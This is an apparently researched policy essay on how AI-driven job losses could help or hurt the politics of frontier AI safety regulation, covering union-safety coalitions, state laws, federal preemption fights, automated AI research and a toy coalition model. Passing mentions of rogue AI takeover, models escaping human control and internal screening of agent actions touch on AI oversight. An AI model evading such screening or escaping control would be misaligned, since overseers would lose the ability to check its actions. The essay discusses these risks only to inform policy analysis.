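| Human sign-off on AI decisions | Saves some jobs, depending on how long each check takes | Helps where AI controls something dangerous, such as a power grid | Partial |
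| Notices of lay-offs caused by AI | Provides evidence but prevents no lay-offs | Almost none | None |
| Halt to new data centres | May make AI scarcer; costs construction workers jobs | Could slow stronger models unless developers build abroad | Partial, and it divides workers |
| Testing models before release | Almost none, since a safe model can still replace clerks | Can catch dangerous abilities early | None |
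| Independent audits of developers | Almost none, unless auditors also examine workplace software | Show whether developers keep their safety promises | Little |
| Pause before stronger models | Delays losses from future models but not from current ones | Gives researchers and governments time to prepare | Strong, but it may cost construction jobs |

Rules requiring human sign-off protect fewer jobs than they might seem to. Suppose an insurer's 50 clerks each settle 20 claims in an eight-hour day, for a total of 1,000. AI then takes over the decisions, and a new law requires a person to approve each one. If approval takes two minutes, the insurer needs just over four clerks. If it takes 12 minutes, the insurer needs 25. A union would therefore want thorough checks, and so would anyone relying on a human reviewer to stop a dangerous action. But a sign-off rule for insurers would not stop a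 chatbot from helping someone with a weapon.

Lay-off notices, such as those in Hawley and Warner's bill, would mainly help unions and legislators learn what is happening. Since 2025 New York has asked employers who report mass lay-offs whether automation was a reason.

Testing could work against threatened workers. Employers hesitate to hand work to a system that makes unpredictable mistakes, so better testing may make it easier to replace staff. The effect is probably small, because tests for catastrophic risk measure dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a pathogen, rather than routine errors like mistakes in invoices.

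Compensation can divide the two groups more directly. In September 2026 Senator Mark Kelly proposed a federal trust fund for workers, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). If such a fund depended on AI revenue, a long pause would reduce the money available to displaced workers. Senator Ron Wyden's bill avoids this problem, though like Kelly's it would not limit the technology. It would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

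### Leicht's three courses

In February 2025, Leicht argued that job politics may crowd out safety policy. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had recently announced the Stargate data-centre project at the White House. The companies' leaders promised enormous changes to science and productivity there, and journalists repeatedly asked what would happen to jobs. Leicht expects AI politics to follow this pattern. Legislators and reporters have limited time, so a proposal with no obvious connection to employment will get fewer questions, headlines and bills.

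He sees three options for advocates of safety regulation. One is to side with threatened workers and industries, who might support slowing AI development. That would win a costly policy many supporters, but it would make safety look anti-technology, and officials who want rapid progress would stop listening.

Safety advocates could instead side with the companies building AI. Many already share the companies' belief that advanced AI could do enormous good, and in early 2025 the technology industry had allies in the White House. But if voters turned against the industry, a new government might discard the safety agenda along with everything else the industry had supported.

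Or they could stay out and offer technical proposals to both parties. This avoids making enemies, but a politician has little reason to spend effort on a proposal that helps neither side. Leicht doubts that this approach could achieve a development slowdown or a large international organisation. It also requires discipline from every organisation, because if a few join one party's campaign, the other party may stop believing that the rest are neutral.

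The party in power lost heavily in the midterms, which was bad for anyone who had chosen the second course. Siding with workers whose jobs are threatened now looks less politically damaging than it did in 2025, although the president can still veto bills until January 2029.

Leicht's later post, *AI & Jobs: Politics without Policy*, describes another way that safety advocates could lose influence. In his account, politicians will ask experts on advanced AI what to do about jobs, and the experts have few answers that a mainstream party could introduce as a bill. A majority of Americans opposed a universal basic income in 2020, required human sign-off sounds like bureaucracy, and firms would eventually find ways around bans on using AI. If the experts can't offer anything better, he expects politicians to adapt familiar policies such as port automation rules, tariffs or breaking up technology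 companies. The experts would then have less access to politicians when the discussion turned to other dangers.

He suggests combining measures, for example by presenting barriers to adoption as a way to give developers time to build tools that assist workers. That is close to the reasoning behind a pause, but the delay would have a different purpose.

### The case for taking up jobs

The direct reply to Leicht is that safety advocates need the attention that jobs attract. In October 2026, about twice as many Americans listed jobs and the economy among the top issues for politicians as listed AI. Free Systems notes that no more than 1 per cent of respondents to a Fox poll earlier that year named AI as the country's most important issue. Majorities in both parties want the government to protect workers and to keep AI under human control, so a candidate could promise both without having to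 choose between groups of voters.

In *how ai becomes a political crisis*, a 2026 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Leicht argued that even a little unemployment caused by AI could upend national politics, especially if it stopped young office workers from starting careers. The interview also covers subsidies for hiring junior staff, which would help the group most clearly harmed so far and would not restrict AI.

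Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue instead that job losses are themselves a safety problem. They borrow a distinction between decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a rogue AI, and accumulative ones, in which damage to the economy and institutions builds up until it causes a catastrophe. Polarisation and declining shared prosperity could contribute to an accumulative catastrophe. They also cite research suggesting that people who are no longer needed as workers lose some of their influence over how society runs.

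The weak point is that several things have to go wrong in turn for unemployment to lead to catastrophe, and Hazra and colleagues don't estimate how likely that is. They also argue that people judge distant catastrophes badly, which is a reason not to focus only on the risk of a takeover, but the same problem affects their own long-term forecast.

The paper's recommendations would also give safety advocates less than its title suggests. Hazra and colleagues call for modern unemployment insurance, retraining, payment for creators whose work trains AI, labelling of AI-generated content, and a role for workers in making AI policy. They doubt that slowing AI would work, because development may move elsewhere. They also want researchers to release open models, including the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Open weights would weaken the largest companies' hold on the industry,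 but nobody, including a regulator, could recall them if the model turned out to be dangerous. A coalition built on this programme could therefore oppose some safety regulation.

Advocates disagree about how widely to recruit. *ai safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for safety advocates to visit unions, churches and town halls, and suggests that concern about concentrated power could unite people whose other motives differ. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. Leicht disagrees in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He expects a popular movement to associate serious organisations with protesters whom officials dismiss as cranks, and fears that support which now looks spontaneous would come to look manufactured.

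Two articles offer some evidence for his worry that a movement would lose control of its message. The jasmi.news newsletter essay *AI populism's warning shots* predicts that most newcomers to AI politics will care more about their existing causes than about AI. Many see the technology as a project that billionaires are forcing on the public to cut jobs and increase surveillance. People with that view may support strict rules, but they may also dismiss warnings about rogue AI as the same billionaires' marketing. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little to connect striking screenwriters, residents protesting against a data centre, and researchers writing about superhuman machines.

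Experiments give only modest support to the idea that alarm about jobs would increase support for safety rules. In a study by Battiston and colleagues, a pessimistic statement only slightly raised support for stronger regulation of technology companies. Participants did not have to choose between protecting a job and testing an AI model.

### SB 1047 and the actors

California's SB 1047 is the best-known attempt to combine the two causes. The 2024 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Leicht treats it as a precedent for siding with threatened workers, because safety advocates sought and won the support of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The bill contained nothing about film work, so it would not have directly protected the actors'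 jobs.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings or for critical decisions. His reasoning favours restrictions on deployment, which most unions ask for.

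Twelve days earlier, Newsom had signed two bills that SAG-AFTRA wanted. One protects performers from contracts that give away their digital replicas without clear terms, and the other restricts replicas of dead performers. The union had also backed the safety bill, so its failure shows that an occupation can win its own demands without its allies winning theirs. One veto doesn't show that union support was useless, since the industry's opposition was strong and the union may have helped the bill get as far as it did.

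A year later Newsom did the reverse. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, the narrower safety law. Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, a bill sponsored by the state's labour federation that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. A governor who wants to appear balanced on AI can give each side of a coalition a win in a different year, and one side's win doesn't give the other what it asked for.

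### The safety laws that passed

Three large states now have safety laws for developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

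Unions played a small part in the California law. The three advocacy groups that sponsored it were not unions. The law gives representatives of workers affected by AI three of the 14 seats on a body planning a public computing cluster, but that body has no authority over private models. There is even less evidence of union involvement in the New York and Illinois laws.

Among workers, the California law most directly benefits the developers' own staff, because it protects those who report dangers. None of the three laws stops an employer from replacing people with AI.

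Labour won its protections in these states separately from the safety laws. A 2024 New York law prevents state agencies from using automated systems to displace their employees, and Illinois restricted AI therapy a year before it passed its safety law. Free Systems compiled a dataset of state AI bills from the past three years and found that most dealt with narrow, immediate problems, especially child safety and schools. The labour bills were also modest. State legislators were therefore not turning fear of job losses into broad limits on AI, and safety advocates had no large labour bill to attach their demands to.

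Leicht doubted that costly safety measures could pass by staying out of partisan fights, and so far he has been right. The laws that passed this way require developers to publish, report and submit to audits, but none imposes a pause.

### Stopping Congress from overriding the states

Labour and safety advocates have had more success defending state laws than writing them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

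The AFL-CIO and the Teamsters opposed the override, as did safety organisations, child-safety groups, 17 Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties. Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley opposed it from the right, and Dario Amodei called it too blunt an instrument. Most of these opponents wanted to protect different laws. Tennessee's musicians wanted to keep a law against imitating their voices, unions wanted to keep the power to regulate AI at work, and safety advocates were counting on bills in California and New York.

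Cooperation was easier because the groups were blocking an override of state laws. Each group only had to want to keep at least one state law, whereas passing a new law would have required them to agree on its content. The vote is also weak evidence of what these groups would support together, because a senator who cared only about musicians would have voted the same way as one who cared about engineered pandemics.

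Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 to preempt state enforcement of AI laws, and again failed to get the language into law (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt to override the states since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

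Later proposals in Congress offered safety advocates something in return. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and Tech Times names unions and consumer advocates in its account of the revolt. A safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

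The two groups had different reasons to object. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports that a draft circulating that month left most companies that use AI outside its direct scope. Unions, whose members deal with those companies every day, would have gained little from it. Safety advocates could have accepted a stronger version, because a national audit requirement would cover every leading American developer at once.

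Senate negotiators came closer to such a version in September. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A safety advocate may value the power to block a model more than the three state laws combined, whereas a union could lose state workplace protections and get nothing in return. If Congress returns to this bargain, the alliance that won the 99–1 vote could break up. Unions would have more reason to stay if the federal law also covered AI at work or left states free to regulate it.

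Neither draft had become law by early December. Members of the next Congress want stricter rules, but Londono (2026), writing from a free-market perspective in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill has to survive a presidential veto. An override needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. If Democrats hold 261 House seats and 56 Senate seats, as seemed possible the day after the election, they would need 29 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, even if every Democrat agreed. Hawley might vote for limits that protect jobs, but the other ten senators are harder to identify.

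### The Affordability and Jobs Act

The AI-related measure that did get through Congress that autumn was mainly about energy. Two senators from each party introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 30 September 2026. It would speed up federal environmental reviews and make it harder to withdraw permits for energy and infrastructure projects. Data centres would have to pay all their associated transmission costs, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026).

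The Senate passed the permitting bill on 19 November by 62 votes to 33, with support from 15 Democrats (ABC News, *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*, 2026). The House followed on 1 December by 249 to 176, and 46 Democrats voted for it, although their leaders opposed it (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*, 2026). President Trump had urged Congress to pass the bill, and the White House celebrated its passage. On 3 December it was awaiting his signature (Sweeney, *House Passes Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, 2026).

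This bill's sponsors describe it as a reform of federal permits for infrastructure, and nothing in their account concerns state laws on testing models, AI therapy or dismissals. The dispute is about who can stop or delay construction. The bill is easy to confuse with the attempts to override state AI laws, partly because some opponents use the same vocabulary. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) calls it a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry that preempts the few powers local, state and tribal authorities have over technology companies.

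The bill would protect householders from part of the cost of data centres while making it easier to build the power plants and lines that supply the centres. Two Democratic senators from Oregon, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, wanted an amendment to ban data centres on public land, but Republicans blocked a vote on it. So a few weeks after voters rejected data centres in 40 local ballots, Congress addressed their electricity bills but did not slow construction. Hawley was one of two Republican senators who voted against the bill.

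Opposition to data centres is the broadest coalition against the AI industry so far, and this episode suggests how legislators can satisfy some of its members without acting on jobs or safety. Householders who joined to get lower electricity bills then have less reason to keep campaigning. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) had predicted in September that a weak measure on electricity costs was the only action on AI that Congress could plausibly take before the midterms, despite warnings of a threat to humanity.

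### The people who build AI

Employees and executives of AI companies are another possible source of support for safety regulation. They have been involved since at least the debate over SB 1047, when more than a hundred current and former employees of leading developers signed a letter in favour of the bill, although several of their employers opposed it.

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees went further in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

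That request overlaps with job protection. A rule that slows automated AI development limits the use of AI in one occupation, AI research, much as a law restricting AI therapy limits it in another. Protecting their own jobs is unlikely to be the signatories' main motive, since their stated concern is the speed of progress and many of them own shares that could lose value if development slows. The rule would still keep people involved in work that companies would otherwise automate. It would help an insurance clerk only by delaying the models that might later replace her.

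Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

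Amodei warns about both catastrophic risk and the loss of entry-level office jobs, but none of these measures would prevent an employer from replacing junior staff. Once a model had passed its tests and the waiting period was over, its developer could sell it to any office in the country.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes an industry shaping rules to serve itself, for example by making them too expensive for competitors. If testing and audits cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, and 10 per cent for one that earns $100 million. The larger company might gladly pay if the rules forced the smaller one out of the market.

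A revenue threshold reduces this danger. Under New York's $500 million threshold, the smaller company would be exempt, and a company just above it would pay 2 per cent. The proposed waiting period would also mainly affect the leading companies, since a company well behind them wouldn't have a much stronger model to hold back. But companies could still gain from a federal law if it replaced stricter state rules or let them help choose the evaluators. Whether the charge is right depends on details that legislation would have to settle, and a safety rule can be good even if an executive supports it out of self-interest.

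Some people who care about workers share this suspicion. Hazra and colleagues warn against letting OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shape AI policy, and want unions and smaller firms involved as a counterweight. Unions might distrust a plan that AI executives wrote even if they agreed with every measure in it, and few Americans trust those executives. A safety law that relied on the companies for support could therefore lose voters who would otherwise favour it.

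Employees have more credibility than executives on this point because they are asking for limits that could cost them money. They also have inside knowledge. But like programmers elsewhere, they have influence only while they are hard to replace, and the automated development they want to slow could make them easier to replace.

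## How would different sequences of job loss change the prospects for safety regulation?

Job losses can help safety regulation only if they turn enough voters against the AI industry, those voters back rules on the most capable models, and legislators act before developers build models that could help make a weapon of mass destruction or escape human control. Nobody knows when such models will arrive or whose jobs AI will take next. Junior office workers could continue to lose work gradually while most other people keep their jobs. AI could automate AI research long before most other work. Drivers and other manual workers could lose work within a few years of office workers, or many occupations could lose work almost at once.

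### Junior office workers first, and slowly

The payroll records so far look most like this sequence. People in their early twenties lose because firms do not hire them. Older employees gain from software that speeds up their work, customers gain from cheaper documents and advice, and construction workers gain from building data centres.

People who miss out on jobs because AI reduces hiring would have trouble identifying themselves. Suppose 5,000 people in a city apply for 1,000 junior office jobs, and AI then lets employers cut the number of jobs to 800. Of the 4,200 applicants who fail, 4,000 would have failed anyway. Fewer than 5 per cent of the rejected applicants would be right to blame AI, and nobody could say which 200 they were. By contrast, a clerk whose employer replaces her with software knows why she lost her job.

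Young people who never got an office job have little political leverage beyond their own votes and their parents'. They would probably ask for help getting a first job, such as subsidies for employers who hire graduates, or for relief from student debt. A legislature could grant all of this without regulating how companies develop models.

Slow losses also give people time to change careers. Someone who failed to find office work in 2024 may be a nurse or an electrician by 2030, with different political worries. If dangerous models arrive within a few years, slow losses will have created little political pressure by then. If they take 15 years, the pressure may be greater, but politicians will have had a long time to direct it towards hiring subsidies. Safety laws would have to rely on the support they already have, which is wide but a low priority for most supporters.

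### AI research first

AI developers have good reasons to automate their own work before anyone else's. They use the tools they build, so they don't have to persuade a customer to adopt them. They can often tell quickly whether new code runs or a change has improved a model, which makes AI's mistakes easier to catch. Their staff are expensive, and no licensing board reserves the work for people.

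Three leading developers published evidence on this in the autumn of 2026, each measuring something different. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1 per cent in March, according to a Reuters report on KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Claude worked with people on more than 90 per cent of the research but did none of it fully autonomously.

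About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time that month. The company screens each action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or over 21,000.

AI could lead a quarter of the work without speeding it up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data and staffing figures and interviewing roughly 15 employees.

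That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to release a model.

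OpenAI published a second report under the same title in November, with success rates for its coding agents. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46 per cent of the time in October, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the most intensive users ran up bills of as much as $23,000 a day, and that OpenAI still calls people central to AI development.

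Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), was more cautious. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI had taken over some parts of the work with people still involved. A few weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors, a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Companies have reasons to be cautious about acceleration in safety reports and enthusiastic about it in interviews, so neither statement is conclusive.

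A company can automate large parts of its research and still speed up the whole only a little. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 spent writing code and 60 spent waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI does the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 64 days, so it goes only about 1.6 times as fast overall.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the opposite direction, from the overall speed to the help that researchers must be getting. She works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If the two contribute equally and only the methods speed up, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, because (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2. Cotra then assumes that

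pace of new methods = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, tripling the pace requires nine times the labour. Her own range is four to nine times, and she raises it to about ten because each new method is harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

Cotra's calculation depends heavily on METR's uncertain estimate. Using the same formula with equal contributions, an overall speed of 1.1 times the old pace implies a labour speed-up of only 1.4 times, a speed of 1.4 implies 3.2, and a speed of 2.9 implies 23. Her most alarming conclusion is that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, within a year. That conclusion also depends on the acceleration continuing, though Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck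 that would prevent this over the next year.

Elsewhere in the economy, widespread job losses could take much longer. In November the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its capabilities index, on tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. A model can therefore greatly help AI researchers while employers in other industries still need their staff.

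In this sequence, AI researchers lose work first, perhaps tens of thousands of them at most. Nearly everyone else still gains. Patients and customers get better products, electricians get more construction work, and even the researchers often own shares in their employers. The researchers have too few votes to matter, but they know what the models can do, and they can resign, write open letters or report dangers to regulators. Some already want governments to be able to slow automated AI development, so the occupation under threat would be asking for safety regulation itself.

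If AI research were automated before clerical work, the most dangerous capabilities would arrive before public pressure from job losses, since AI would be helping to build stronger models while most clerks still had jobs. Low unemployment might even reassure voters that nothing dangerous was happening. Safety laws would then depend on researchers, existing public worry, and restraint by the companies. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced models. Until a government uses that option, a company ahead of its competitors gives up little by supporting it.

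### Office work, then driving and other manual work

If drivers, warehouse staff and shop workers lost their jobs a few years after office workers, the people who had lost work would come from more parts of the country and from both main American parties. Displaced office workers would live mostly in cities and suburbs, where many people vote Democratic, while many drivers and warehouse staff vote Republican. Neither party could then dismiss limits on AI as something only the other side's voters wanted.

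Office workers, drivers, and dockworkers would still bargain separately. Office workers' influence comes mostly from their votes, while drivers have the Teamsters union and dockworkers can close a port. Each group would ask for a deployment restriction on its own work, such as human approval of insurance claims or a safety operator in every truck. A union that won an operator in every cab would have less reason to campaign for limits on automating clerical work. By then, some clerks would have found other work and would benefit from cheaper deliveries, so they might have less reason to support the drivers.

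The building trades would probably be among the last to lose work, and until then they would gain from the construction of data centres and power plants. AI companies would therefore keep their most useful union allies longest and lose them only if robots that could wire a building became cheap.

Software that can help design a pathogen or break into a computer network can be developed without advances in robotics. Reliable self-driving cars, by contrast, took more than two decades to develop, according to *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Tawil 2026). In this sequence, the bipartisan coalition would therefore probably form after the most dangerous capabilities arrived, unless drivers and warehouse workers began to campaign when they saw what had happened in offices.

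### Many occupations nearly at once

AI could also become good enough at most office tasks within a short period, and a recession could then push many firms to reorganise in the same year. Programmers, claims clerks, junior lawyers and customer service staff would lose work together. Owners of AI companies and retired people on secure pensions would gain. Tawil lists therapists, judges, construction workers and food service workers among those whose jobs will probably be safe in the near future. Most consumers would pay less for legal advice or software, but the savings would do little to help households that had lost their wages.

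Few of the people who lost their jobs could strike effectively, because AI could already do their work. But they would have an enormous number of votes and little doubt that AI was the cause. Their first demand would probably be for income. When the pandemic closed workplaces in 2020, many governments began paying wages or extra benefits within weeks. Some people would also demand that companies switch the systems off or stop building stronger ones. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies to pay benefits to millions of people would be reluctant to agree.

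AI that could do so many jobs would probably be able to do much of AI research too, so the danger and the political pressure would arrive at about the same time. Legislators in an emergency might pass a stricter safety law than they would consider today. But they would be working in a hurry and might choose whatever bill was already available, so safety advocates would need a workable one ready before the crisis.

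### A small model with invented numbers

The table uses invented numbers to work through the arithmetic of coalitions, which helps explain why the spacing of job losses could matter as much as their total. Weight is the political influence of an average member of the group, including turnout, money and contacts. Support is the percentage of the group who would vote for a party because it promised to limit AI.

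| Group | Share of adults | Weight per person | Points (share × weight) | Support before and after job loss | Year of job loss, one group at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior office workers | 10% | 0.5 | 5 | 20%, then 70% | 2 |
| Established office workers | 25% | 1.4 | 35 | 20%, then 70% | 4 |
| Drivers, shop and warehouse workers | 25% | 0.8 | 20 | 20%, then 70% | 6 |
| Building and repair trades | 10% | 1.0 | 10 | 20%, then 70% | 8 |
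| Retired people and others without paid work | 30% | 1.0 | 30 | 10% throughout | Never |

Total support is the sum of each group's points multiplied by its percentage of support, and a law needs 50 points. In year 4, for example, both groups of office workers have lost their jobs and the others have not. Support is then

(5 × 0.7) + (35 × 0.7) + (20 × 0.2) + (10 × 0.2) + (30 × 0.1) = 37

In the alternative order, all four working groups lose their jobs in year 5. The same number of people lose work as in the table, and the average date of job loss is also the same.

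If the groups lose work one at a time, support for limits rises from 17 points in year 1 to 19.5 in year 2, 37 in year 4 and 47 in year 6. It passes 50 only in year 8, when the last working group loses its jobs. Until year 6, people who have lost work have less combined weight than those who still have work or a pension. In years 6 and 7, those who have lost work hold 60 of the 100 points, but 30 per cent of them do not back limits, and too few people in the other groups do to bring support above 50. If all four groups lose work together, support jumps from 17 to 52 in year 5. If the most dangerous models arrive in year 7, a law would be possible in time only with simultaneous losses.

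In the staggered case, the government can also ease political pressure cheaply by compensating 10 per cent of adults in year 2 and then dealing with the next group, as port employers on the American West Coast once paid the longshoremen already working there for their agreement. Paying 70 per cent of adults in the same year would be much harder.

Two changes make the model more realistic. Workers who fear AI may support limits before they lose their jobs, so the first change raises support in the group next in line to 60 per cent as soon as the group ahead of it loses work. People who lose their jobs may also lose influence, because they leave unions, have less money and vote less, so the second change halves each person's weight two years after job loss. The table shows total support under the staggered order.

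| Years | Basic version | Next group anticipates | Weight halves after job loss | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| 2–3 | 19.5 | 33.5 | 19.5 | 33.5 |
| 4–5 | 37 | 45 | 35.3 | 43.3 |
| 6–7 | 47 | 51 | 33 | 37 |
| 8–9 | 52 | 52 | 31 | 31 |

If workers anticipate losing their jobs, the law passes in year 6 instead of year 8, because the building trades no longer have to lose their jobs first. If displaced people lose influence, support peaks in year 4 and then declines, even though more people lose work. With both changes, support comes closer to 50 but never reaches it.

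If the job losses are instead simultaneous and all workers see them coming two years ahead, support rises to 45 in year 3, still too little for a law, and reaches 52 in year 5 as before. If the workers' weight then halves, support stays at 52 for only two years and drops to 27.5 in year 7, which would give legislators little time to act.

If a law needed only 35 points of support, the ranking of the two orders would reverse, with the staggered order producing a law in year 4, a year before the simultaneous order. That is close to Chakravorti's view that educated office workers are influential enough to make politicians respond before other occupations suffer. Changing which group loses work first matters less in the basic version. Even if the building trades lost work first and junior office workers last, support would reach only 49.5 points before the last group joined.

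The assumption that 60 per cent of threatened workers would vote on the issue is also generous, given how few people in Battiston and colleagues' experiment signed a petition. And the model's figures are for support for limits on AI in general. If only half of the voters who supported limits also wanted rules on the most capable AI models, 52 points of support for limits would mean 26 points for safety regulation.

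### Leicht's two phases

Leicht forecasts a slow start, in which AI looks like ordinary automation for some years, followed by a much broader shock as it replaces people more generally. Leicht expects AI at first to be better than people only in narrow fields such as software engineering. People would still manage the AI and do the parts of each job that it could not. When AI makes a service cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that employers need as many workers as before. As goods and services made with AI get cheaper, work that only people can do, such as nursing, also becomes relatively more expensive and better paid.

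This phase ends when AI agents no longer need people to manage them or fill in gaps in their fields, and are good at so many fields that displaced workers have few places to go. People could then keep a job only by working for less than the software costs. Suppose an AI agent does a clerk's daily work for $40 and the price halves each year. After three years the price is $5 a day, which the clerk cannot live on.

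People who warn early about job loss could lose credibility if employment stays stable during the first phase, even if they turn out to be right. Leicht compares this with safety advocates who exaggerated how soon people would misuse AI and were then taken less seriously.

If predicted job losses don't happen, warnings about AI safety could lose credibility too, because some of the same people warn about both. A senator who remembers that Amodei predicted severe job losses by 2030, and who has seen few, may also discount his warnings about dangerous models, even though the two predictions need different evidence.

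Leicht advises explaining the expected sequence from the start and supporting modest measures such as wage insurance now. These would help people during the first phase and calm a debate that might otherwise divide along party lines. He also wants AI companies to disclose more about how businesses use their models, and statistical agencies to collect more detailed data on automation.

A warning that things will look normal for now is hard to test, because it fits the same evidence as the view that things will stay normal. People who believe in a second phase therefore need to say in advance what would distinguish the two. Leicht's forecast would gain support if AI agents increasingly completed whole projects without managers and displaced workers stopped finding comparable jobs in other fields. If neither had happened after several years of much better models, he would have reason to abandon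 it.

His gap of about five years also assumes AI's abilities won't improve so suddenly that the phases merge. He thinks training AI for jobs without clear measures of success will be slow and expensive, and that political resistance will delay its adoption. METR's estimates for Anthropic weaken the first reason. Faster AI research would shorten the period in which early warnings look wrong, but would also leave legislators less time to act.

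### The intelligence curse

Some people fear that workers will lose political power once employers no longer need them, an idea called the "intelligence curse". The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some governments that live on oil revenue to neglect their citizens because they don't need citizens' taxes or skills. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies might come to depend on data centres as those governments depend on oil. Leicht describes one way workers could lose power: people whose work has no economic value gain nothing by withholding it, and they may become too weak politically to negotiate another source of income.

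On this argument, workers who still have bargaining power could use it to win lasting protection, such as a legal right to a share of AI revenue, but those who wait until AI has replaced them might win nothing. Screenwriters could strike in 2023 because studios still needed them. Staggered job losses would therefore be dangerous, because each group would negotiate only after losing its strongest means of pressure, while the groups that still had theirs would see no need to use it.

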